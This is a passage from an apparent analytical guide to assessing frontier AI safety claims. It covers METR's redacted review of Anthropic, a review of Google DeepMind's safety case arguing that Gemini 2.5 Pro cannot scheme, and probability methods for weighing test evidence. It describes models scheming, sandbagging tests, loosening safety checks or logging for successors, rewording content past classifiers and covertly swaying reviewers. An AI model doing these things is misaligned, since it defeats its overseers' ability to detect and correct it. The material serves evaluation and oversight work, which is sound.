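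METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026, was close to the reverse, because METR had very deep access but could show very little for it. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six person-months on the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, compared with about four for Barrett and colleagues' whole review.

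Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states its top-level conclusions freely but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

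These terms were still better than October's in one respect. On paper, they limited the right of removal to non-public information, while October's terms allowed the removal of anything, including unwelcome opinions.

METR also saw the private version of the August risk report, and comparing it with the public version shows why an assessor should insist on such access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a critical commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An assessor with only the public version could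 not have known how close the estimate was to two.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced its new policy on October 15, five days before a review that it had the power to veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy, and was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

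The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, including in how tests can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use) and that METR used them mostly for data analysis.

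The promise of access seems real, since eleven weeks inside a company gives an assessor far more than reading a report does. But "employee-like" describes what METR may see, and employees normally aren't free to publish what they see. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, readers got the conclusions but less than half of the best evidence.

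In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, the law and policy journal that published the article, summarises her answer as a call to do more to make evaluation meaningful, viable, effective and transparent. METR's experience partly supports her doubt. The company being assessed decided what readers could see, and as long as access is voluntary, it can presumably also decide how much to give next time. An assessor can ask for a contract that specifies what readers will see and how much access the next assessment will get, and that names someone outside the company to settle disputes over redactions.

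### Why developers keep evidence back

Developers withhold details for two main reasons. Some details would help people misuse a model. For example, a list of prompts that get past a filter is good evidence about the filter, but it would also show people how to get around it. Other details are commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power a company uses or how it trains its models. METR accepted both reasons in 2025 and thought that publishing the withheld details would have added little to safety or transparency.

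In November 2026 Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly about safety, since a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should not want to help its rivals move faster. But a company trying to protect its lead would give the same reason. Assessors can seldom separate the two motives, so they do better to ask what a competitor could do with the information in each redacted passage.

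Attackers can also steal confidential information from assessors, so each assessor that receives a developer's training methods adds to the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems systematically. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a case against secrecy, writing in a personal capacity about METR's investigations, including her own. She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that producing concrete evidence is more urgent than checking those claims. Publishing the evidence, she says, would let developers copy each other's safety practices, since rivals find it socially and legally hard to share details in private. It would also bring in outside scientists,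 who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from fast development. Other people could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her argument is strongest for evidence about controls, which it would be good for rivals to copy. It is weaker for evidence about how fast a company's research is going, because the details that would persuade an outsider may also help a competitor. Anthropic's redactions concerned research speed, so they do not show that it would be equally secretive about, say, its monitoring.

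Some methods let an assessor see more evidence without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This suits short documents such as board minutes. It works badly for data when auditors cannot take notes, because they cannot redo a calculation later. Illinois will let developers forbid note-taking. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors take notes that stay locked up at the company between visits.

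The paper also proposes that an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive for people to share directly. The auditor then has to trust the system, which is awkward if it is the developer's own model and the auditor is assessing whether that model can be trusted. The auditor should at least check a sample of its summaries against the originals.

Another of the paper's proposals is to publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators who have the full text can act on it. They can also compare the two versions, which makes the company less likely to cut a passage merely because it is embarrassing. If only a single figure is sensitive, the company can often publish a ratio or a range instead.

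### Reporting on evidence that readers cannot see

In an October 2026 post on its approach to risk assessment, METR reserved the right to disclose whether the company made any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, applies this rule and states that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

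After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked about redactions. Lucas Sato of METR replied that they covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of them had affected the conclusions. METR made a similar disclosure in the spring 2026 pilot, stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

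A reader can treat those two documents almost as if they were complete, but a reader who disagrees with METR's November assessment lacks most of the material needed to argue against it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Cotra would like outside scientists to have to trust only that evaluators are not lying, but readers of the November assessment also had to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

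The rule applies only to what a company removes from the text, so readers will not learn from it about records the company never showed METR or criticisms METR decided not to make. METR also does not have to say whether the hidden evidence is reassuring or alarming. "Our conclusion depends on redacted evidence" could mean that the public evidence looks alarming and the private evidence is reassuring, or the opposite.

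An assessor can fix most of this with careful wording. Take a finding that a developer's filter blocks most dangerous requests, based on logs that the developer will not let anyone quote. "We reviewed confidential evidence and agree with the developer" gives the reader nothing to work with. A better version would run roughly like this:

> The assessors think the filter stops most people who lack special training. Their main evidence is four weeks of logs, which they chose themselves and read at the developer's office. The developer removed the figures from this report because they would help attackers. The logs made the assessors more confident than the published tests had, and the assessors would have given no opinion without the logs. They saw no logs from before March, and they relied on the developer's word that the logs were complete.

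This version identifies the evidence by type, along with who chose it and who removed it. It separates what the assessors saw from what the developer told them, and shows which way the hidden evidence moved their judgment. With these details, a reader who distrusts the developer can discount the finding entirely, because the published tests don't support it.

Assessors should state in their report any disagreement among themselves. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Disclosing a split like this helps readers who cannot see the evidence, because they have few other signs of how hard it was to interpret.

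Sometimes a developer will not allow even a general description. The assessor can then withhold an opinion on the claim and list it among the claims they could not assess, provided the contract does not let the developer redact the list.

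## Testing the structure of the argument

Even with excellent access, an assessor may not know what a developer's test results prove. The next step is to work out how the developer gets from those results to the conclusion that the system is safe, and to look for flaws in that reasoning. The fullest public example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), which analyzes Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims.

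The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's confirmation bias.

Their method, Assurance 2.0, comes from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) adapted this standard from the philosophy of knowledge. Bloomfield also helped write the review, which gave the team expertise but means that the paper's favorable assessment of the method is not independent.

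### Writing the argument out

The reviewers used a notation called claims-argument-evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement that the developer wants others to accept, such as "the model cannot evade our monitors". Evidence is what the claim ultimately rests on, such as a test result. The argument is the stated reason the evidence supports the claim, or the reason several smaller claims together support a bigger one. Writers often leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them.

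Another common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions" but works in much the same way. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces both notations to Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s and notes that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. An assessor who demands proof will therefore reject most safety arguments. It is more useful to ask whether the support for each step is strong enough for the decision at stake.

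In simplified form, Google DeepMind's argument looks like this:

1. The model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
   1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how it can use those facts.
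      - It would need the stealth because humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and oversight of AI will work at least as well. (Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".)
      - It would need the awareness because experts agree that it would. (Evidence: two papers.)
   2. The model lacks at least one of the two abilities.
      - It lacks the stealth because it did worse than humans on tasks that stand in for real scheming.
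      - It lacks the awareness because it failed a second set of stand-in tasks.

The basic logic holds. If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks one of them cannot cause it. The reviewers nevertheless objected to showing only that the model lacks at least one. A model with stealth alone could do damage if someone put the information it needed in its prompt, and a model with awareness alone might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

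That objection is to step 1.1. If harm does require both abilities, a shortfall in either one prevents it, and the argument is stronger because only one of the two shortfalls has to be real. But if one ability is sometimes enough, step 1.2 no longer supports the conclusion. Even a model that lacked both might then cause harm using information and permissions that staff had given it.

The outline also makes missing reasons easier to see. Google DeepMind attached its test results directly to its claims, without separately arguing why the results supported them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) calls such a gap a "leap of faith". Its example goes straight from "a cage surrounds the motor" to "the press is safe to operate". A reader needs a claim in between, about operators trapping their hands in the machinery, to see why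 the cage matters and which other dangers it doesn't address.

### The order of the checks

The same standard reproduces a method that Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments, published in 2007. The reviewer first identifies the main claims, assumptions and evidence, then looks for structural faults, such as a circular argument, a claim with no support or a piece of evidence that supports no claim. Third, the reviewer checks whether the developer has explained each step of the argument well enough for an outsider to follow. The reviewer challenges the reasoning only after these checks. A further step is to audit the evidence, which includes checking that the cited documents exist and support the claims.

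Kelly advises reviewers to consider stopping when a step of the review goes badly, because what looks like a weak argument in the fourth step may just be the poor explanation found in the third. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in the first place. Spriggs (2020), in slides for engineers, recommends an even earlier check, which is to send back any document whose only claim is, in effect, that it is an assurance document.

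The Google DeepMind reviewers followed a similar order. After background reading on the method, each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. They then checked its purpose, scope and logic, built their own model of the system, and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Next, some weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples to the theory behind it. Finally, they developed three counter-cases, which are organised arguments against the safety case.

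The reviewers first read the case alone. When they pooled their notes, they had already found many of the problems they later spent weeks on, and it was clear that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety work spotted problems more easily. An assessor with little time could probably get much of the benefit of a full review by having a few experienced people read the case separately and compare notes.

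The notes also contained doubts that nobody had time to pursue. For example, the safety case addresses whether the model can scheme, but not whether it is inclined to. It also treats the ability as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might be able to scheme only a little, or only sometimes.

### Scope and definitions

Google DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought that, without a social consensus on the threshold, the company had to say what scale of harm its case covered. They needed a definition to continue, so they used existing laws and government risk scales to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands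 of casualties.

The top claim is also much broader than the reasoning beneath it. The paper mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but the claim in its diagram covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. The claim is worded with more certainty too, with "could not" where the abstract has "almost certainly incapable". According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The argument therefore depends on oversight far more than a reader of the abstract would expect.

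The diagram's claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", a placeholder that nobody replaced with an actual model and deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether X meant the model alone or also the software around it, such as its tools, memory and safety filters. They wrote their own description of a realistic system with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the people who review outputs, the access rules and the logs. Google DeepMind's tests had examined only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

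Y was "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and a large cloud business. A mistake by a model that edits code for billions of phones could do far more harm than a mistake by one that helps a few researchers. The reviewers assumed that exposure could be high, and concluded that the case needed the rigour that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers apply to their most dangerous systems.

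Finally, the paper extends its conclusion to "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but gives no measurable condition that would end this extension sooner. Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking, because a model that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful. The company should therefore state which observations would make the case expire.

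### Routes to harm that the argument left out

A safety case can address every danger it lists and still fail because it leaves one out. Google DeepMind described three threats: a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. To check whether that list was complete, the reviewers made their own before relying on the company's, and worked out what abilities a model would need to carry out each threat.

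In one scenario, an AI coding assistant causes harm without scheming. An engineer gives it access to systems close to live operation. The assistant changes some settings as well as the code and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it. An ordinary variation in traffic then causes the new settings to bring down cloud services that hospitals and payment companies use. Stealth and situational awareness would have helped, but the model needed only to write code.

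In another scenario, a model weakens the defences that will later have to contain its successor. It might slightly loosen the scoring in a safety test or add an exception to a logging system. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this kind of route as low to moderate, but rising as models write more of a company's code. They also thought a model might not need the stealth of the most skilled humans, since there could be too much AI-written code for anyone to examine each change closely.

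The coding accident is a counterexample to the broad claim in the diagram but not to the narrower claim about scheming. Google DeepMind could fix this by adding "by scheming" to its top claim. The narrowed claim would no longer cover accidents, so an assessor who accepts it should ask which other document does. The second scenario is more serious because it involves scheming and challenges the assumption about how much stealth a model needs. However, the evidence for both scenarios is thin. The plausibility ratings are a small group's judgements after brainstorming and research, and nobody tested whether Google's actual controls would have caught these changes.

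### Looking for defeaters

A defeater can rebut a claim, by offering evidence that it is false, or undercut it, by showing that it does not follow even if everything offered in its support is true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of someone who concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is going 80 miles an hour. Learning that the car is on a private road undercuts this conclusion, even though the car is still going 80.

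Two of the Google DeepMind reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for each part and then criticised the other's list. The published list has twenty defeaters. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including that AI agents may act too fast for people to oversee and that it had compared the model with a small, noisy set of human scores.

The company did half the work of finding flaws in its own safety case, and it deserves credit for that. But it still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Listing a defeater under limitations is only a start. A developer can deal with it honestly in three ways: answer it with evidence, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or accept the risk openly and give a reason.

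An assessor cannot investigate every doubt, because someone can always think of another. To help sort them, NCC Group (2024), a security firm, suggests asking how confident the assessor is in the claim and what effect it has on the decision. For example, a noisy human baseline matters little if the model scored far below every human, but a lot if the scores were close.

### The premise about human oversight

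In its safety case, Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. This premise deserved more attention than the rest because, if it is wrong, a much less stealthy model could be dangerous, and tests showing that a model is less stealthy than the most skilled humans would provide little reassurance.

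The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.

So they looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system, and the usual controls did not stop a bad change.

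CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that a disastrous change can get past ordinary controls, which a saboteur could exploit, but not that a saboteur could count on it. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid enormous positions from his employer. They could have emphasized that case more, since it is the closest to scheming.

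The comparison between AI and employees has other problems. An AI can produce more work than people can realistically review, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. It may also write code too complex for its reviewers to understand. A company has economic reasons to review AI less closely than staff, because close review takes the time the AI was meant to save. Google DeepMind mentioned several of these points in its own list of defeaters.

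*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) reworks the same safety case and withdraws the step that treats oversight of AI as equivalent to oversight of humans, because the original lacked evidence for it. The new version relies mainly on controls, so it is less vulnerable to many doubts that would defeat a pure inability claim. The paper also finds a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether. That may be the right direction for capable models, but the safety case would then depend on showing that the controls work, which requires testing them.

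The reworked case still has open defeaters. One is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using AI agents. The paper rates this as a serious doubt that no further evidence or better argument can remove. A developer can only watch for such changes and state that it has accepted the risk.

### The evidence underneath

Once assessors know what each piece of evidence is meant to show, they can judge how well it shows it. Kelly's method lists six qualities to check. The Google DeepMind case has a problem with each of them, although the reviewers did not use Kelly's labels.

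| Quality | What the assessor asks | Problem in the Google DeepMind case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence deal with the whole claim? | The tests examined the model but not the tools, memory and people around it |
| Dependency | Do separate pieces of evidence share a weakness? | Nine of the eleven awareness tasks turned on the same trick |
| Definition | Is the claim too loose or too narrow to be useful? | The paper did not define "severe harm" |
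| Directness | Does the evidence bear on the claim itself? | A model could fail a stealth task because it planned badly |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern the right system? | Results for one model had to support claims about its successors |
| Robustness | Would a small change overturn the conclusion? | The company described its pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary" |

The awareness tasks show why an assessor should count kinds of evidence and not just tests. Nine of the eleven tasks required the model to realise that it could not finish a job without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers thought the eleven tasks amounted to about three distinct tests.

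Of the five stealth tests, they considered two informative. In one, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the evidence. In the other, it had to reword forbidden content to get it past a classifier. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

For each result, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that, on Google DeepMind's tasks, the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the particular kind of awareness tested. They found only weak support for the broad claims that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. They gave these ratings in words because numerical confidence would have rested on subjective guesses. The two people who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs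 "not directly useful".

This gap between narrow and broad claims can be hard to notice in ordinary prose. A busy executive may treat "the model failed our stealth tests" and "the model is not stealthy" as the same finding. When the argument is laid out step by step, they are separate claims, and the developer has to justify inferring the second from the first.

### Building the case against

A developer can answer a list of twenty doubts one at a time without ever addressing their combined weight. In a counter-case, the assessor builds an organised argument for the opposite side, with its own claims and evidence, and the developer has to respond to the whole of it. In principle, an assessor can use a counter-case to argue that a system is unsafe, but the three in this review were meant only to show that Google DeepMind had not yet justified its conclusion.

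The first challenges the use of test results. Its strongest point is probably about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. A model able to scheme would have a reason to hide that ability, so a poor score could mean that the model is harmless or that it is hiding something. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem but took no measures to rule it out. The reviewers add that tests of outward behaviour alone can never provide enough confidence for such a dangerous system. They note that makers of other safety-critical systems typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion.

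The point about sandbagging applies to nearly any use of a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability, so it is not unique to this case. An assessor can still ask for specific countermeasures, such as looking for signs of the ability inside the model or using techniques meant to draw out hidden skills. The one-in-a-billion standard is less helpful because no AI developer can come close to demonstrating it, so it cannot help anyone choose between a careful developer and a careless one. It does give a regulator a reason to require more than test results.

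The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. People who monitor automated systems also get tired, ignore alarms and trust the machine too much. The most telling evidence is from the company's own experiments, in which models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. The company ran these experiments to measure the models' abilities, but they are also evidence of how well people oversee the models.

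The third argues that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The reviewers wanted to know how Google DeepMind controls changes to a model after testing, whether a model could tamper with the test software, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether staff can report problems without blame. Other high-risk industries expect answers to such questions. A test result describes one version of a model at one time, and only the organisation can make sure that it still applies later.

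### Judging a case that may have been research

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, though Google DeepMind may not have written it for that purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, which summarises the model's properties and tests, cites the case, but a later version of the company's framework describes its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a decision to release the model to pre-empting regulation, and could not settle on one.

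If the case was a research exercise, several of the criticisms are harsh, because researchers do not need a hazard log or a list of people with veto powers to show what an argument against scheming could look like. The unsupported premise about oversight and the leap from test tasks to real use are faults even in a research exercise. Developers could prevent this confusion by stating on the first page which decision, if any, the case supports.

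The reviewers praised Google DeepMind's clear claim about inability, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model is aligned. They also praised its thoughtful tests, which the company had released for others to use. They found the case more open about its structure and weak points than most public justifications. They wrote that its gaps reflected the state of the field and were not peculiar to Google DeepMind.

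Google DeepMind played a small part in the review. Mary Phuong, the lead writer of the safety case, clarified the top claim early on, but nobody at the company had to answer the twenty defeaters or supply missing documents. Some of the gaps may therefore be in what the company published rather than in what it knew, so the review is better evidence about the public argument than about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

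The reviewers also worried that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. This is a real risk because a company that publishes nothing gives critics no argument to criticize. Comparisons of developers should treat a missing argument as worse than a flawed one, or the most open companies will look the least safe.

### Fallacies in older safety arguments

Flawed safety arguments are much older than AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British authorities formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety arguments. Two reviewers separately read each argument and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list.

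| Safety argument | Fallacies in the final list | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 29 | 15 | 18 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 3 (one withdrawn) | 0 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 14 | 10 | 8 |

In the first argument, about two-thirds of the fallacies involved reasons that had little to do with the conclusion. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that flight crew training was well designed. Four statements supported it, but three showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. A developer makes the same mistake when it cites a monitoring policy as evidence that its monitors work.

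The airspace argument was that the whole sky would be safe if each region was safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. A developer reasons similarly when it tests a language model alone and then draws a conclusion about the same model when it has tools, memory and access to company systems.

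The Swiss argument was the most convincing, even though it claimed that the clay would remain stable enough for at least ten million years. It offered several separate lines of argument for safety. However, it described its treatment of uncertainties as conservative without giving evidence, and it omitted the scenarios that the Swiss experts had suggested and then dropped.

The totals for the aircraft argument imply that the two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies. Some of the difference comes from a recurring flaw that one reviewer marked every time and the other marked only at first. But each also found two instances of misleading language that the other did not. A single reviewer will probably miss a lot, so an assessor should use at least two and have them read separately.

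Greenwell and colleagues compiled 33 fallacies in eight groups from these cases and five existing lists. One that AI assessors will recognise is arguing from ignorance, which means claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has found any. The claim becomes reasonable if the developer describes a thorough search that found no others. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters in a similar way.

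The counts support only limited conclusions. They come from just three arguments, which the researchers chose partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two of the arguments were preliminary. A fallacy in an argument also does not make an aircraft unsafe. Greenwell and colleagues left deliberate deception out of their list because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. An assessor who works for the public should be more hesitant to make that assumption about a company that is selling a product.

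### Signs that an argument is hollow

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but several together are a good reason for auditors to return the document before spending weeks on the evidence.

- No possible test result would make the top claim false. "We take appropriate steps to manage risk" is an example, because the developer decides what is appropriate.
- The headline covers all severe harm, but the text deals with only one way of causing it.
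- A box labelled "expert consensus" or "threat modelling" leads to a paragraph of opinion, or to papers that support a weaker claim.
- The evidence describes effort, such as hours of testing or policies written, where the claim is about how the system behaves.
- A long list of tests turns out to measure two or three things.
- The developer reports that it found no sign of danger but does not describe how hard it looked.
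- The argument would read the same for a different model, because nothing in it depends on how this one is built or used.
- The limitations section contains a doubt that would sink the conclusion if true, and the conclusion is just as confident as if the doubt were not there.
- The assessor can cross out a major piece of evidence without weakening any claim, which suggests that the developer reached the conclusion first and collected the evidence afterwards.
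- Nothing would make the argument expire, even though the developer is already training the next model.

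## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

An argument can avoid these faults and still rest on weak evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone break into a company's network, and offers as evidence that the model failed every task in a hacking test. An assessor has to decide how much that result should raise confidence in the claim. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case rated the support in words, as moderate or weak, but a short calculation underlies ratings of this kind.

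### What a failed test proves

The weight of a result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong support for the claim. If the ratio is 1, the result has no bearing on the claim, even if the test looks impressive.

Suppose the assessor is 80% sure, before seeing any results, that the model lacks the ability. A model without the ability would have a 95% chance of failing every task and a 5% chance of passing at least one by luck. A model with the ability would still have a 30% chance of failing every task, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio for failing every task is 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2.

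Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would lack the ability, and 760 of those would fail everything. Of the 200 that have it, 60 would fail everything. So 820 models would fail everything, and 760 of those, or 93%, would lack the ability. The test has therefore raised the assessor's belief that the model lacks the ability from 80% to 93%.

A single success would count for much more. Only 40 of the 800 incapable models pass any task, compared with 140 of the 200 capable ones, so one pass would cut the assessor's belief that the model is incapable from 80% to 22%. A developer that dismisses one success among many failures as a fluke may be ignoring its most informative result.

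The final figure also depends on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who began at 50% would end at only 76% after the same complete failure. Assessors should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own starting belief.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which a high final figure hides weak evidence. Confidence that a program is correct is about 98.5% before testing and rises to 99.5% after the program passes its tests. But a faulty program would pass the same tests 33% of the time, partly because the testers' standard for a right answer is unreliable, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. These numbers are also hypothetical, but a developer that is sure of its model from the start can easily produce the same effect.

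Extra tests help only if they could have turned out differently. In the hacking example, failing a second test that is equally informative and independent of the first raises belief that the model is incapable from 93% to about 98%. But suppose both tests depend on the same trick. A capable model that missed the trick once will probably miss it again, say 90% of the time, while an incapable model fails again 98% of the time. Belief then stays at about 93%. This is why Google DeepMind's nine awareness tasks that shared one trick added so little to one another.

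### Models that do worse than they could

The least certain number in the hacking example is the 30% chance that a capable model fails everything. It depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can rewrite the instructions, give the model better tools, let it try many times, or train it further on similar tasks. A model may also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a capable model more likely to fail, so failure becomes weaker evidence that a model is incapable.

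| Chance that a capable model fails every task | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model lacks the ability, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 93% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 86% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 79% |

In the last row, every capable model fails every task on purpose. Complete failure therefore makes the assessor slightly less confident that the model is incapable, because an incapable model sometimes passes a task by luck.

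A developer can often measure, instead of guessing, the chance that a model with a given ability will fail a test for it. It can run the test on a model known to have the ability and see how often that model fails. It can also train a model to hide an ability, then check whether testers who do not know about the training can recover it. Neither check is conclusive, because a model that hides an ability without being deliberately trained to may hide it better than one that was.

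The assessor should also ask whether the model's scores rose when testers put more work into elicitation. If each extra week raised them, the latest score is probably not the model's limit. If a month of extra work by a new team changed nothing, weak elicitation becomes a less likely explanation for the failures, though the model could still be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

### How doubts add up

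A safety argument usually depends on several claims all being true. Suppose there are five, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are not, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two claims are ever false together, because the five 5% chances of error then add up to 25%. It is 95% if the claims can only be false together, because of one underlying mistake. To be 95% sure of the whole argument when the claims are independent, the assessor has to be about 99% sure of each.

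Doubt shrinks when two lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim about software that testing supports with 95% confidence and automatic code analysis supports with 90%. If the two methods err independently, both are wrong only 0.5% of the time, so combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are independent and sufficient, and get just under 90%.

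This last step looks too harsh because it leaves the assessor less confident with two lines of evidence than with testing alone. If the only worry is that the methods share a weakness, the assessor can still rely on the 95% from testing, and allowing for that gives about 99%.

A third formula takes a weighted average. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the system copes with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. An average makes sense for a machine that meets hazards by chance, but it is a poor choice for the misuse of AI because attackers can look for the weakest control and concentrate on it. An assessor shown a single combined figure should ask which formula produced it and why that formula was chosen.

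### Confidence in a cyber-misuse case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried such calculations on an inability case for cyberattacks. They thought the case might be adequate for the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need stronger arguments.

The argument's top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it. The first is that the model would not help attackers with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on the company's ability to react, and even this inability case therefore depends partly on a control. In a hypothetical version of this part written by Barrett and colleagues, the company detects any new kind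 of attack within one day, updates its safety case within five days, and takes the model offline within one more day.

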